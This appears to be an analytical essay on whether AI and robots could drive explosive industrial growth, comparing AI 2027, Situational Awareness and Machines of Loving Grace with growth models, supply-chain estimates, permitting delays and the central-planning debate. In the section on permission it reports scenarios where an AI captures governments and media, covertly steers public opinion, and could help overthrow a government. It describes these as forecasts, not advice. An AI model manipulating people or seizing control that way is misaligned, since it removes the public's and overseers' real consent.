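In simulation, a robot can practise a movement millions of times without breaking anything. Engineers often randomly vary the simulated friction, weight and lighting so the software learns movements that still work when reality differs from the simulation. The more training robots can do in simulation, the stronger Aschenbrenner's case that robotics is largely a software problem.

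But a simulator contains only the physics that its makers put into it. It is useful for practising how to lift a box, but it is unlikely to reveal that a new kind of gear cracks after 3,000 hours.

Robots can learn from other robots' experience too. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on a humanoid that it had seen only on a two-armed research robot, without special training for the new body. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that by July 2026 a smaller model could adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data. If that holds for new designs generally, teaching each prototype to move will add very little to a six-week round. Skill transfer also supports AI Futures Project's argument about fleets, since data from old robots would remain useful for new ones.

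Robot reliability has been uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own results for the July models. A humanoid picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in only 45.7%. With more dexterous hands, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in.

In November, Parada (2026) announced the next model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable for turning images and instructions into movement. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Depending on the type of task, success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, and the robots worked 20% to 30%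 faster.

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes how DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers. One AI model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

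The preparation time is more relevant to trial and error than the success rate. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training produced large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is short enough for the schedule in *AI 2027*. But the robot's body already existed, so the trial doesn't show how many prototypes Apptronik needed to design it.

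The remaining 4% could take much longer to eliminate. If a robot picks one bracket a minute, a 96% success rate means a mistake about every 25 minutes, while 99.9% would mean one about every 17 hours. Rare mistakes are also slow to study. At 99.9%, engineers would need about 10,000 attempts to see ten failures, which would take one robot a week of continuous work. A hundred robots could do it in under two hours. Large fleets therefore make rare mistakes much faster to find, as AI Futures Project expects. They help much less with studying wear, because running a hundred robots for an hour each doesn't show what happens to one robot after a hundred hours.

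### Mathematics needs no prototypes

AI has advanced fastest where it can check its ideas on a computer. Smith wrote his essay soon after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map meets a certain condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. A computer can confirm a counterexample just by checking that the map meets the condition and gives the same output for two different inputs. If each check takes a second, a computer can do more than 3.5 million in the six weeks it takes to test one prototype.

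These results show that AI can now make discoveries that eluded good mathematicians for decades, so it is hard to argue that human intelligence was already close to the useful limit in every field. They support Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team on how quickly research can move when experiments take little time and money. Jones's model also predicts such results in a field that consists almost entirely of thinking, and Amodei has no reason to dispute them. But they are little help in estimating how many prototypes it would take to develop a physical product such as a robot arm.

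Smith contrasts them with a physical world that has hardly changed, noting that America has slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years ago. This is weak evidence for Amodei's view, because trucking companies would take time to adopt even a perfect self-driving truck, and employment figures can't separate that delay from the time engineers need to develop one.

A better test would compare AI-led and human-led teams designing similar machines, and count the rounds of physical testing between the first prototype and mass production. Both teams would have to build the same number of prototypes per round, because otherwise a bigger budget could be mistaken for greater intelligence. *AI 2027* would look much more plausible if the AI-led teams cut the number of rounds from ten to three, and each new generation of AI needed fewer. If the number levelled off at six or seven while the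 AI kept getting smarter, Amodei would be right that some of the repetition can't be eliminated.

Chipmaking would be a good place to start measuring whether AI reduces trial and error. Engineers simulate a new chip thoroughly before a factory makes it, but many designs still need to be corrected and made again. Companies know how many versions each chip took, so they could see whether AI is bringing the number down. For robots, researchers could borrow a method that Jones recommends for measuring AI's effect on science. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, broke the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI at the time managed 21% of the work. Breaking a gearbox project into tasks the same way would show which tests AI can already replace with predictions, and how often those predictions are wrong when someone builds the gearbox.

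## Whether machines can make the things that are scarce

Even if AI could design a perfect robot arm without a prototype, someone would still have to build a factory to make the arms. Forecasters who agree on this reach opposite conclusions about growth because they disagree about whether machines can build the factories. Extra intelligence soon adds almost nothing to output if the number of factories stays fixed, but output can keep growing if machines can build more, because each round of building eases the shortage.

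### If the stock of factories stays fixed

Let *K* be physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, and let *I* be the intelligence that directs them. Suppose that output is

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*I*).

This is the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones uses for research tasks. If *K* stays at 1, more intelligence has these effects:

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
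| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 2 |

Doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 raises output by a third, but increasing it from 100 to infinity adds only 1%. Similarly, better control software at a car plant can cut waste and keep the line moving, but once every machine runs at its mechanical limit, smarter software can't improve the plant any further.

The formula belongs to a family that economists call constant-elasticity-of-substitution functions:

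*Y* = [τ*K*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

τ is the weight on capital, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The example uses τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 in the example. If only one input grows, output approaches a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1 (the inputs are complements), but not when it is above 1 (they are substitutes).

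Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply this function to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They divide work into a physical sector, which needs a person or machine on site, and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. In their model, AI can take over all the remote work, but the two sectors remain complements, with an elasticity of 0.6. They borrow that figure from research on capital and labour in American manufacturing because nobody has measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work.

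In one of their simulations, AI takes over all remote work within five years, and the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because physical capital and the number of workers don't change. In another, where the sectors are substitutes with an elasticity of 1.33, wages dip during the transition but can later grow without limit.

Kording and Marinescu treat physical capital as nearly stationary because it grows slowly compared with AI. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while American capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year. But these figures come from an economy in which people build and program the machines, so we can't infer from them how fast capital would grow if robots did the building, which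 is the point in dispute.

The ceiling on output also need not be low. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2, which they chose to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. If both inputs start at 1, that weight and their elasticity let output grow about elevenfold before it levels off. Across the other weights they try, the ceiling ranges from 32 times the starting output at a weight of 0.1 to 5 times at 0.35. Elevenfold growth over ten years is 27% a year, so even an economy with fixed capital might grow extremely fast for a while.

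### If machines build the factories

Now suppose that AI and robots do all the work, as in Aschenbrenner's "factorio-world", so that output is proportional to capital. Each year the economy turns part of its output into new capital, and some of the old capital wears out. Dividing both amounts by the existing stock gives

growth = (share reinvested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation.

Suppose an economy reinvests 60% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, growth is 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15% a year, and the economy doubles about every 4.6 years.

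If the same economy reinvested only 20% of its output, it would grow by 1.7% a year, which is normal for a rich country. A country today could not reach 15% growth just by investing more, because it would soon run out of workers.

Faster growth requires each unit of capital to produce more. The table keeps reinvestment at 60% and depreciation at 5%.

| Growth | Output per unit of capital, as a multiple of the example |
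|---|---|
| 20% a year | 1.2 |
| 30% a year | 1.6 |
| Doubling every year | 3.7 |
| Doubling every 7.6 months | 5.7 |
| Doubling twice a year | 7.2 |

Saving more would not be enough to close the gap. Even if the economy in the example reinvested all its output, it would still take about 2.4 years to double.

These numbers are only illustrative. The formula treats all capital as interchangeable, although a house can't be used to build a factory. It also leaves out construction time, land, ore, energy, new technology and the years it would take to build the first robots. Still, the result is close to a published baseline scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI automates all work over 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites this scenario alongside Aschenbrenner's forecast.

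Some of the omitted factors would make growth faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that doubling the industries that make AI and robots would more than double output if the larger population of AIs improved efficiency at all. Growth would then accelerate instead of continuing at a steady rate, after a gradual start in which people helped build the first robots.

Other economists think the formula overestimates growth. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) mainly objects that steady growth requires output to be exactly proportional to capital, which is a "knife-edge" case. If doubling capital produces even slightly less than double the output, growth must eventually slow. The essay responds to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review a dozen arguments about whether AI could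 raise growth to 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that new ideas can make up for diminishing returns to machines. The foundation's essay argues that this is doubtful because research has been getting less productive too.

The objection is right about the very long run but matters less for the next few decades. Suppose output rises with capital to the power of 0.9 instead of 1. Once capital has grown tenfold, each unit produces 21% less, and growth in the example has fallen from 15% to 11%. It falls to 5% only after capital has grown a thousandfold. Even with an exponent slightly below 1, an economy could therefore change beyond recognition before its growth slowed.

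### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, covers both a period when capital is fixed and a period when it replicates itself. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories without people, and eventually nanotechnology builds machines from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar assume plentiful AI that can think as well as top human experts, but no superintelligence.

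They expect AI-directed labour to raise physical output about tenfold, based partly on productivity differences between workers and between firms. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so good instructions might make everyone about twice as productive. Improving a firm by two standard deviations raises its productivity by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, which they round to about three. Together, these gains would raise output about sixfold, so a tenfold increase needs another source, such as displaced office workers moving into physical jobs.

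The statistics measure how much better the best are than the average, but not whether everyone could match the best at once. Some successful firms may have better locations or newer machines. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a one-time gain in which AI makes better use of existing workers and equipment, much as in the fixed-capital model. Their tenfold gain is close to the ceiling implied by Kording and Marinescu's illustrative weight.

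Output can keep growing only once robots replicate themselves. To estimate how fast they could do so with current technology, Davidson and Hadshar mainly calculate how long a dollar of physical capital takes to produce another dollar's worth, by comparing the value that factories add each year with the cost of their buildings and equipment. A second estimate starts with a robot whose work would pay for another robot in about five months, then adjusts for the cost of expanding production that quickly. Makers normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the robot population doubled every year, they would have to recover that cost in one year, so each robot's share of it would be ten times as large. Doubling the population in five months would also require builders to finish factories in weeks instead of a year or two.

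These adjustments lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would do the design and management work, which might account for half the cost of a robot. They put more weight on the factory comparison, and they tentatively expect the first doublings in the real world to take "on the order of a few years".

The yearly figure assumes that the robot economy reinvests everything. A reply below the article concedes that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. The article also points out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. But these industries were small and could buy steel, power and machine tools from a much larger economy, so their growth doesn't show that a whole supply chain can multiply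 as quickly.

### An estimate from the whole supply chain

Binder (2026) tries to measure that supply chain in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Damon Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace all workers while production methods stay as they were in 2017.

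The calculation finds the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. In a year, their output has to cover the materials they use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment for expansion. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the materials needed per dollar of output, *D* the replacements and *B* the stock of capital, and *g* is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible *g*.

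A factory that makes its own equipment can grow less quickly if its suppliers must expand too. Suppose a factory needs a dollar of capital to make a dollar's worth of equipment a year. If it only had to reproduce itself, it could grow by 100% a year, before accounting for wear. If each dollar of output also requires 50 cents of capital in mines, steel mills and power stations, the whole chain can grow by only 67% a year (1 ÷ 1.5).

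Binder's calculation assumes that no input can replace another, so a steel mill without electricity makes nothing, however much ore it has. This assumption is stricter than Kording and Marinescu's, yet he still gets very fast growth. The elasticity in their formula matters a great deal when capital is fixed, but hardly at all when the economy can make more of every input.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder's technical version, adds obstacles one at a time. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

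| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

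Binder's headline doubling time of roughly a year is reasonable for an economy that runs its plants day and night and reinvests almost everything. With today's working hours and every deduction, the doubling time is three years, or growth of about 26% a year, which lies between Amodei's upper figure of 20% and Aschenbrenner's 30%. However, Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for a conversion to be meaningful.

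The cost of robots matters more than the AI Frontiers article suggests. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and can work around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks if it replaces workers who cost $30 an hour. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his technical version, however, that increase would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now. The technical version also puts the current price of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is close to the tenfold higher cost for robots.

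### Getting there from today's economy

The doubling times in the table apply only after the economy has changed its mix of output. Machinery now makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17% in an economy built for maximum growth. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to almost 7%. A country that produces mostly services and consumer goods would need time to make this change.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how long it would take. Binder has an imaginary planner choose the best investments for every industry without letting consumption fall below today's level. He treats electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of progress, because every industry needs power and power stations require a lot of capital. If the economy reinvests up to half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again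 in another 2.3.

This model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, so robots are not the main constraint. For most of the early years, the economy is building the industries that make machines, metals and power stations.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes perfect planning, whereas real investors will build some of the wrong factories. Binder also measures time from when full automation becomes possible, and he admits that investors may not begin to redirect money straight away. But starting from today's economy makes the estimate more pessimistic, because companies will probably have built many more robots and power stations by the time AI can do all human work.

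Better methods could shorten later doublings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder leaves out offices and other things that factories need only because they employ people. He also replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years does nearly all its work after the economy has already doubled in size.

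Some of the most useful methods are old. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, a trade-off that cheap robot labour would make worthwhile again. Binder estimates that such changes, without any new technology, would give a doubling time of four to eight months, a range that includes the 7.6 months implied by *AI 2027*. He is much less sure of this than of the yearly figure, because nobody has tested how far companies could cut the durability of each kind of machine.

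Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder assumes AI that can do all human work and calculates what factories could then do.

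### Where the loop could break

A robot economy has to reproduce every link in its supply chain, including links that a table of 400 industries may not show separately. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suggested that advanced chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that chipmakers could expand earlier to allow for long delays. He admitted that he had not studied the problem in detail and might be missing a shortage within a broader industry category.

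His reply works only if more spending raises production fairly quickly. This is reasonable for concrete and ordinary motors, but doubtful for the most advanced chipmaking machines, whose makers depend on specialised suppliers and on skills that nobody has written down. The model likewise includes the precision reducers that limit humanoid production in a broad category such as machinery, so a dollar spent on machinery buys an average machine even if the economy is short of one particular gear.

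The data on capital, which determine the growth rate, are also coarser than the data on materials. Binder gives each of the roughly 400 industries the capital requirements of one of about 70 broader groups, so an industry that is unusually slow or expensive to expand can look much like the others in its group. This makes the estimate least reliable for the first few doublings, when a single missing part could hold up everything else. Growth could still be fast, since the average may be about right and AI may find ways around the worst bottlenecks.

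Slow construction causes a different problem, because the economy keeps growing while a plant is being built. If the economy doubles twice a year, it quadruples in the year a plant takes to build. To sustain that growth, capital must be four times as productive as it would need to be if construction were instant. At 30% annual growth, it must be only 1.3 times as productive. Long construction times are therefore a strong objection to several doublings a year but a weak one to Aschenbrenner's lower figure.

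Binder responds that factories could be built much faster. Most take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Construction ties up capital for an average of only about half the building time, because builders buy materials as they go. Even if buildings tied up capital for an average of two years, a robot economy that ran day and night and reinvested everything would double in about a year and a half.

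Land and ore are harder to multiply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories can't make more factories "out of thin air", and that land and raw materials would become very expensive as labour became cheap. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that their estimate already accounts for mining, because part of the existing capital would have to mine materials for the rest. Binder finds that metals would slow growth very little, but that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

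*Explosive growth from substitution* describes economic research on land rents during Britain's Industrial Revolution. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, so rents should have risen sharply in an economy that depended on farmland for food and fuel. They stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam replaced energy that had come from the land. This shows that an economy can escape a natural limit by switching to another resource, but not that it could switch in the year or two between doublings.

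Tasks that still need people may be the most serious constraint. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". In their model, machines improve quickly and take over more and more tasks, but output is limited by the tasks still done by people, who improve slowly. An earlier version of their paper found that the resulting acceleration in growth would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

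Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines can take over the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. The argument is sound if those tasks are simple and the workers are willing to move, but weaker if the tasks require a rare skill, since a thousand unemployed accountants can't quickly replace ten specialists who repair chipmaking machines.

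Jones and Tonetti's forecast and Binder's are less contradictory than they appear from the numbers alone, because Jones and Tonetti model gradual automation across the whole economy, while Binder asks what heavy industry could do after automation is nearly complete. Neither shows when robots will be able to do the last 5% of factory work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys several growth models of this kind, calls the paths they predict "radically assumption-sensitive".

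Foundation for American Innovation also objects that there must be enough demand for all these goods. If factory owners spent all their income on more factories, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore absorb more than three doublings of output if poorer people had the money to buy the goods. After that, growth would depend on new products or on buyers with almost unlimited wants, such as governments in an arms race.

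### Where the three texts stand

| Text | Can machines reproduce physical capital? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes, beginning with converted car plants | Within about a year of superintelligence |
| *Situational Awareness* | Yes, once robots can do all human work | During the 2030s, after a few years' delay for robots |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Not addressed | No date |

*AI 2027* and Binder roughly agree about how fast a mature robot economy could grow, but they disagree much more about how quickly it could get started. Binder's economy takes four to five years to double its electricity supply for the first time, while the zones in *AI 2027* are booming within months. Part of the gap is a difference in what they measure, since the zones are a new sector that can buy supplies from the rest of the world and so can double several times before the national power supply has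 to double. The rest depends on superintelligence, which Binder leaves out. One reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* judged its scenario to be perhaps two to four times slower than *AI 2027*'s.

Aschenbrenner's range is too wide to judge as a single forecast. If robots can do all physical work, his lower figure of 30% growth a year follows fairly easily. It needs capital only 1.6 times as productive as in the illustration, and Binder's most cautious estimate nearly reaches it without any new technology. His upper figure, "multiple doublings a year", also requires factories unlike any that exist today. Capital would have to be about seven times as productive, or more than four times if the economy reinvests everything, and construction times would have to be very short.

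Amodei's example of an air force with a fixed number of planes fits the fixed-capital model, and Machines of Loving Grace does not discuss what happens when AI can build the planes. In 2026, however, he suggested that robots might follow powerful AI by a year or two. If robots took two years to arrive, and electricity then doubled in Binder's 4.3 years and again in 2.3, the first doubling would end about six years after powerful AI and the second before the ninth year. Even with no growth before the robots arrived, growth since powerful AI would average about 17% a year, within Amodei's range of 10–20%. But growth during the second doubling would be about 35% a year. Amodei's figure could therefore be right as an average for the decade but much too low for its last few years.

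## Laws, public consent and central planning

Binder's estimates leave out the time it takes to get permission to build. Suppose a robot economy could double every year, but each doubling needed new sites, and each site needed a permit that took two years and couldn't be requested in advance. The economy would then double every three years, growing 26% a year instead of 100%. The permit delay alone would close most of the gap between *AI 2027* and Amodei's 10–20%.

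A special economic zone avoids most of this delay because a government gives permission once for a whole area. The three texts differ on how readily governments would grant such permission and on what an AI would do if they refused.

### Who gives permission

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people at first agree to the zones because they profit from them. By late 2029 the early investors are trillionaires, so new zones are "not a hard sell". The factories also pollute, and expanding into places where people live would once have sparked resistance. But by 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media, and it easily gets permission.

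In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the AI obeys people, and factories still spread quickly. In February 2028 the AI gives the President three options: hold back, race China or make a deal. The President chooses to race, and special economic zones follow. The AI doesn't have to break any laws to build there, because the government has waived them.

Voters have little say in this. In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%, and most people want AI development to stop, but every presidential candidate promises some mixture of safety and winning the race. In May the public gets access to a smaller version of the superintelligence, which has been secretly instructed to improve public opinion of AI. By the November election, the zones have been running for six months.

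AI 2027 also avoids delays from lawsuits. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to a footnote, this works partly because the companies' leaders agree not to sue in return for concessions such as a place in the merged project. It would be much harder to reach such a deal with everyone who lives near a new factory.

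Alexander gives two reasons in Astral Codex Ten for expecting governments to cooperate. The first is that superintelligences would probably be very persuasive, though he thinks the scenario would change little without this. The second is that military and economic rivalry with China would make delay look like "slow-motion national suicide". He compares growth of 25% a year with 50%. If two equal economies grew at those rates, the slower one would be 17% smaller than its rival after one year and 42% smaller after three. That gap is a strong reason to hurry, but it leaves a legislature more time for debate than the scenario does.

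Aschenbrenner also thinks rivalry could force governments to remove barriers, but he expects more resistance elsewhere. However, Situational Awareness lists persuading generals and electorates among the ways a superintelligence could help overthrow the American government. An AI that could do that could presumably persuade a county to rezone farmland, so resistance may be weaker than he expects, at least if someone used AI in this way.

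Amodei expects an aligned AI to respect the limits people set. He thinks it would be unethical to coerce people who refuse AI's benefits, though he expects most of them to change their minds. He writes that people usually adopt new technologies when the choice is their own, while the technologies society holds back, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Robot factories would also depend mostly on collective decisions, so his generalisation suggests that industry would meet more resistance than medicine.

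Amodei wants many of the laws to change. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for stricter rules on AI itself and faster approval for the technologies it helps to invent. Regulators would test the most powerful models much as they test aircraft, and could block their release. Drug regulators, who typically take 7 to 8 years to deal with a new medicine, would prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. His detailed proposals are about medicine, but he mentions energy and materials as fields with the same problem.

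Factories can therefore spread quickly even if the AI is aligned. The AIs in AI 2027's slowdown ending and Machines of Loving Grace could both obey every law, and factories would still spread much faster in a country whose president could suspend the rules within a month. Misalignment makes little difference to the pace in 2028, when both of AI 2027's endings have special economic zones, but it matters in 2030, when the AI in the race ending no longer needs anyone's real consent.

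### The socialist calculation problem

In *AI 2027*, the AI is the central planner of the zones and decides what to build there. Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is how to run an economy efficiently without markets.

Suppose a factory can make a gearbox housing from 10 kg of aluminium, or from 14 kg of steel with an extra hour of machining. The better choice depends on who else needs the aluminium, the steel and the machine. Prices reflect those competing needs. If aluminium costs $3 a kilogram, steel $1 and machining $20 an hour, the aluminium housing costs $30 and the steel one $34. If aluminium then rises to $4, the steel housing becomes cheaper, and the factory can switch without knowing why aluminium is scarce.

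The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that such prices can't exist if the state owns all the factories and materials, because nobody is buying or selling them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek answered that no board could collect the knowledge it would need. A warehouse worker might know that a lorry is about to leave half empty, and a machinist might hear that a drill is wearing out. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and much is out of date by the time it reaches the board.

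The calculations are the easier part for a computer. Binder's imaginary planner finds the best investments for about 400 industries, and a superintelligence could handle far more detail. Hayek's objection is about whether the numbers used in the calculations are true.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection too, because it can turn knowledge that only local people had into data that a headquarters can copy, and can process far more of that data than a human manager. For example, a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now use computers to find this out from sales records.

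Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the fraction of its usual value that the effort keeps if the manager works without headquarters. If headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

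If α is 0.5, joint direction has to make a manager's effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee this result. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, they should own the cafés, as Hayek would have advised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move more firms from the second situation to the first, which would make firms larger and local managers less independent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI might affect Hayek's argument against central planning. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei reports a similar argument from Brynjolfsson, that companies like Walmart and Uber may soon understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei still suspects that an economy, like a chaotic system, is too complex to manage except in a mostly decentralised way.

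Some people who build AI agree with Hayek. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the AI company Thinking Machines argues that central planning fails because people privately hold useful knowledge they acquired through their work, not because of a lack of intelligence. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI makes some kinds of planning much stronger, including logistics and coordination within organisations, but concludes that Hayek's argument still holds.

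People other than the central planner would also have AI. The economist Avi Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters staff hold much of the hard-to-express knowledge in fields like marketing and supply chains. AI could pass that knowledge to a local restaurant owner, who would then need a headquarters less. One person with AI might do work that used to take whole departments.

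If so, the economy would become harder to plan as the planner became smarter. A thousand firms that all deal directly with one another have 999,000 connections, counting each direction separately, and ten thousand firms have about a hundred times as many. AI-run firms could also change their products and prices by the hour. This is a good argument against one AI planning an economy full of independent, AI-run firms, but it is much weaker inside the zones of *AI 2027*, where copies of the same AI direct all the factories and have no reason to hide anything from each other.

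### Does a zone need a full solution?

Large companies already plan extensively. A carmaker allocates engines among its plants without an auction, but it buys steel and electricity at market prices. A young zone could work the same way. It would trade with the human economy, so it could use the outside price of copper instead of working out copper's value itself.

The planner would also have a simpler goal than one running a whole country's economy. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind concerns what millions of people want, but most of the zones' output goes into building more factories, so the planner would need less of that knowledge. Governments have planned this sort of production before. In the Second World War, the United States divided its steel, copper and aluminium among war programmes under the Controlled Materials Plan, and left most other decisions to manufacturers.

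Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula supports the same conclusion. A plant that makes only robot knees is worth little without the plants that make the other parts. If α were 0.1, central ownership would be better as long as directing the plants together made each plant's work more than 1.3 times as valuable.

The AI would also have good access to local knowledge. With a camera on every worker, it could see when a machine was idle. Outside suppliers are a harder problem, because they may have reasons to lie. A gear maker might overstate how many gears it can deliver to win a bigger order, or understate it to get a higher price. A clever buyer can check some of these claims, and competition between suppliers helps discourage lying.

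Planning mistakes would have to be enormous to stop the boom. If an economy doubled every year while reinvesting 60% of its output and losing 5% of its capital to wear, wasting a fifth of all investment on the wrong factories would lengthen the doubling time to about 14 months. Wasting half would lengthen it to about 21 months. These figures assume that the mistakes are spread evenly, but a shortage of one part that every new machine needs, such as bearings, could do much more damage.

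The problem gets harder as the zones grow, because once the robot economy is larger than the human one, outside prices are a worse guide to what its materials are worth. The planner could then calculate its own "shadow prices", which measure how much extra output one more tonne of copper, for example, would allow. These can replace market prices if the planner has accurate information about every production method, including those invented last week.

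Amodei's doubts about central planning are compatible with *AI 2027*'s special economic zones in 2028, when the zones resemble very large companies, but not by 2030, when one AI runs most of the world's industry. Even then, the AI in the race ending has an easier task than a socialist government, because it cares more about building what it wants than about satisfying consumers.

### Permits and real zones

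Data centres already face public hostility, partly because people fear they will raise energy prices. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for any such increase, but he believes the hostility largely comes from wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, cheaper electricity won't be enough to win people over, and factories full of robots would probably be less popular than data centres. *AI 2027* relies on high salaries, company shares and later a basic income to keep people content. That might work, though people would have to receive the money, or at least believe it was coming, before the factories arrived.

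Even where nobody objects, permission can be slow. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental reviews finished between 2010 and 2018 averaged four and a half years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. In AI 2027's race ending, the robot economy grows from its first special economic zones to cover much of the ocean in less than half that time.

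Rules cause some of this delay, and a determined government can remove them quickly. Heatmap's *What Trump's NEPA Wrecking Ball Means for Renewables* describes how the Trump administration effectively rescinded, overnight, all the rules for carrying out the main environmental review law. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would complete full reviews of some energy projects on public land in about 28 days. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had hoped for, but the faster process covered gas, coal and geothermal projects and left out wind and solar. A Lawfare analysis warns that officials could use wider discretion to block infrastructure they dislike as well as to speed up what they favour. This kind of deregulation could hurt a robot economy that runs on solar panels, like the one in *AI 2027*.

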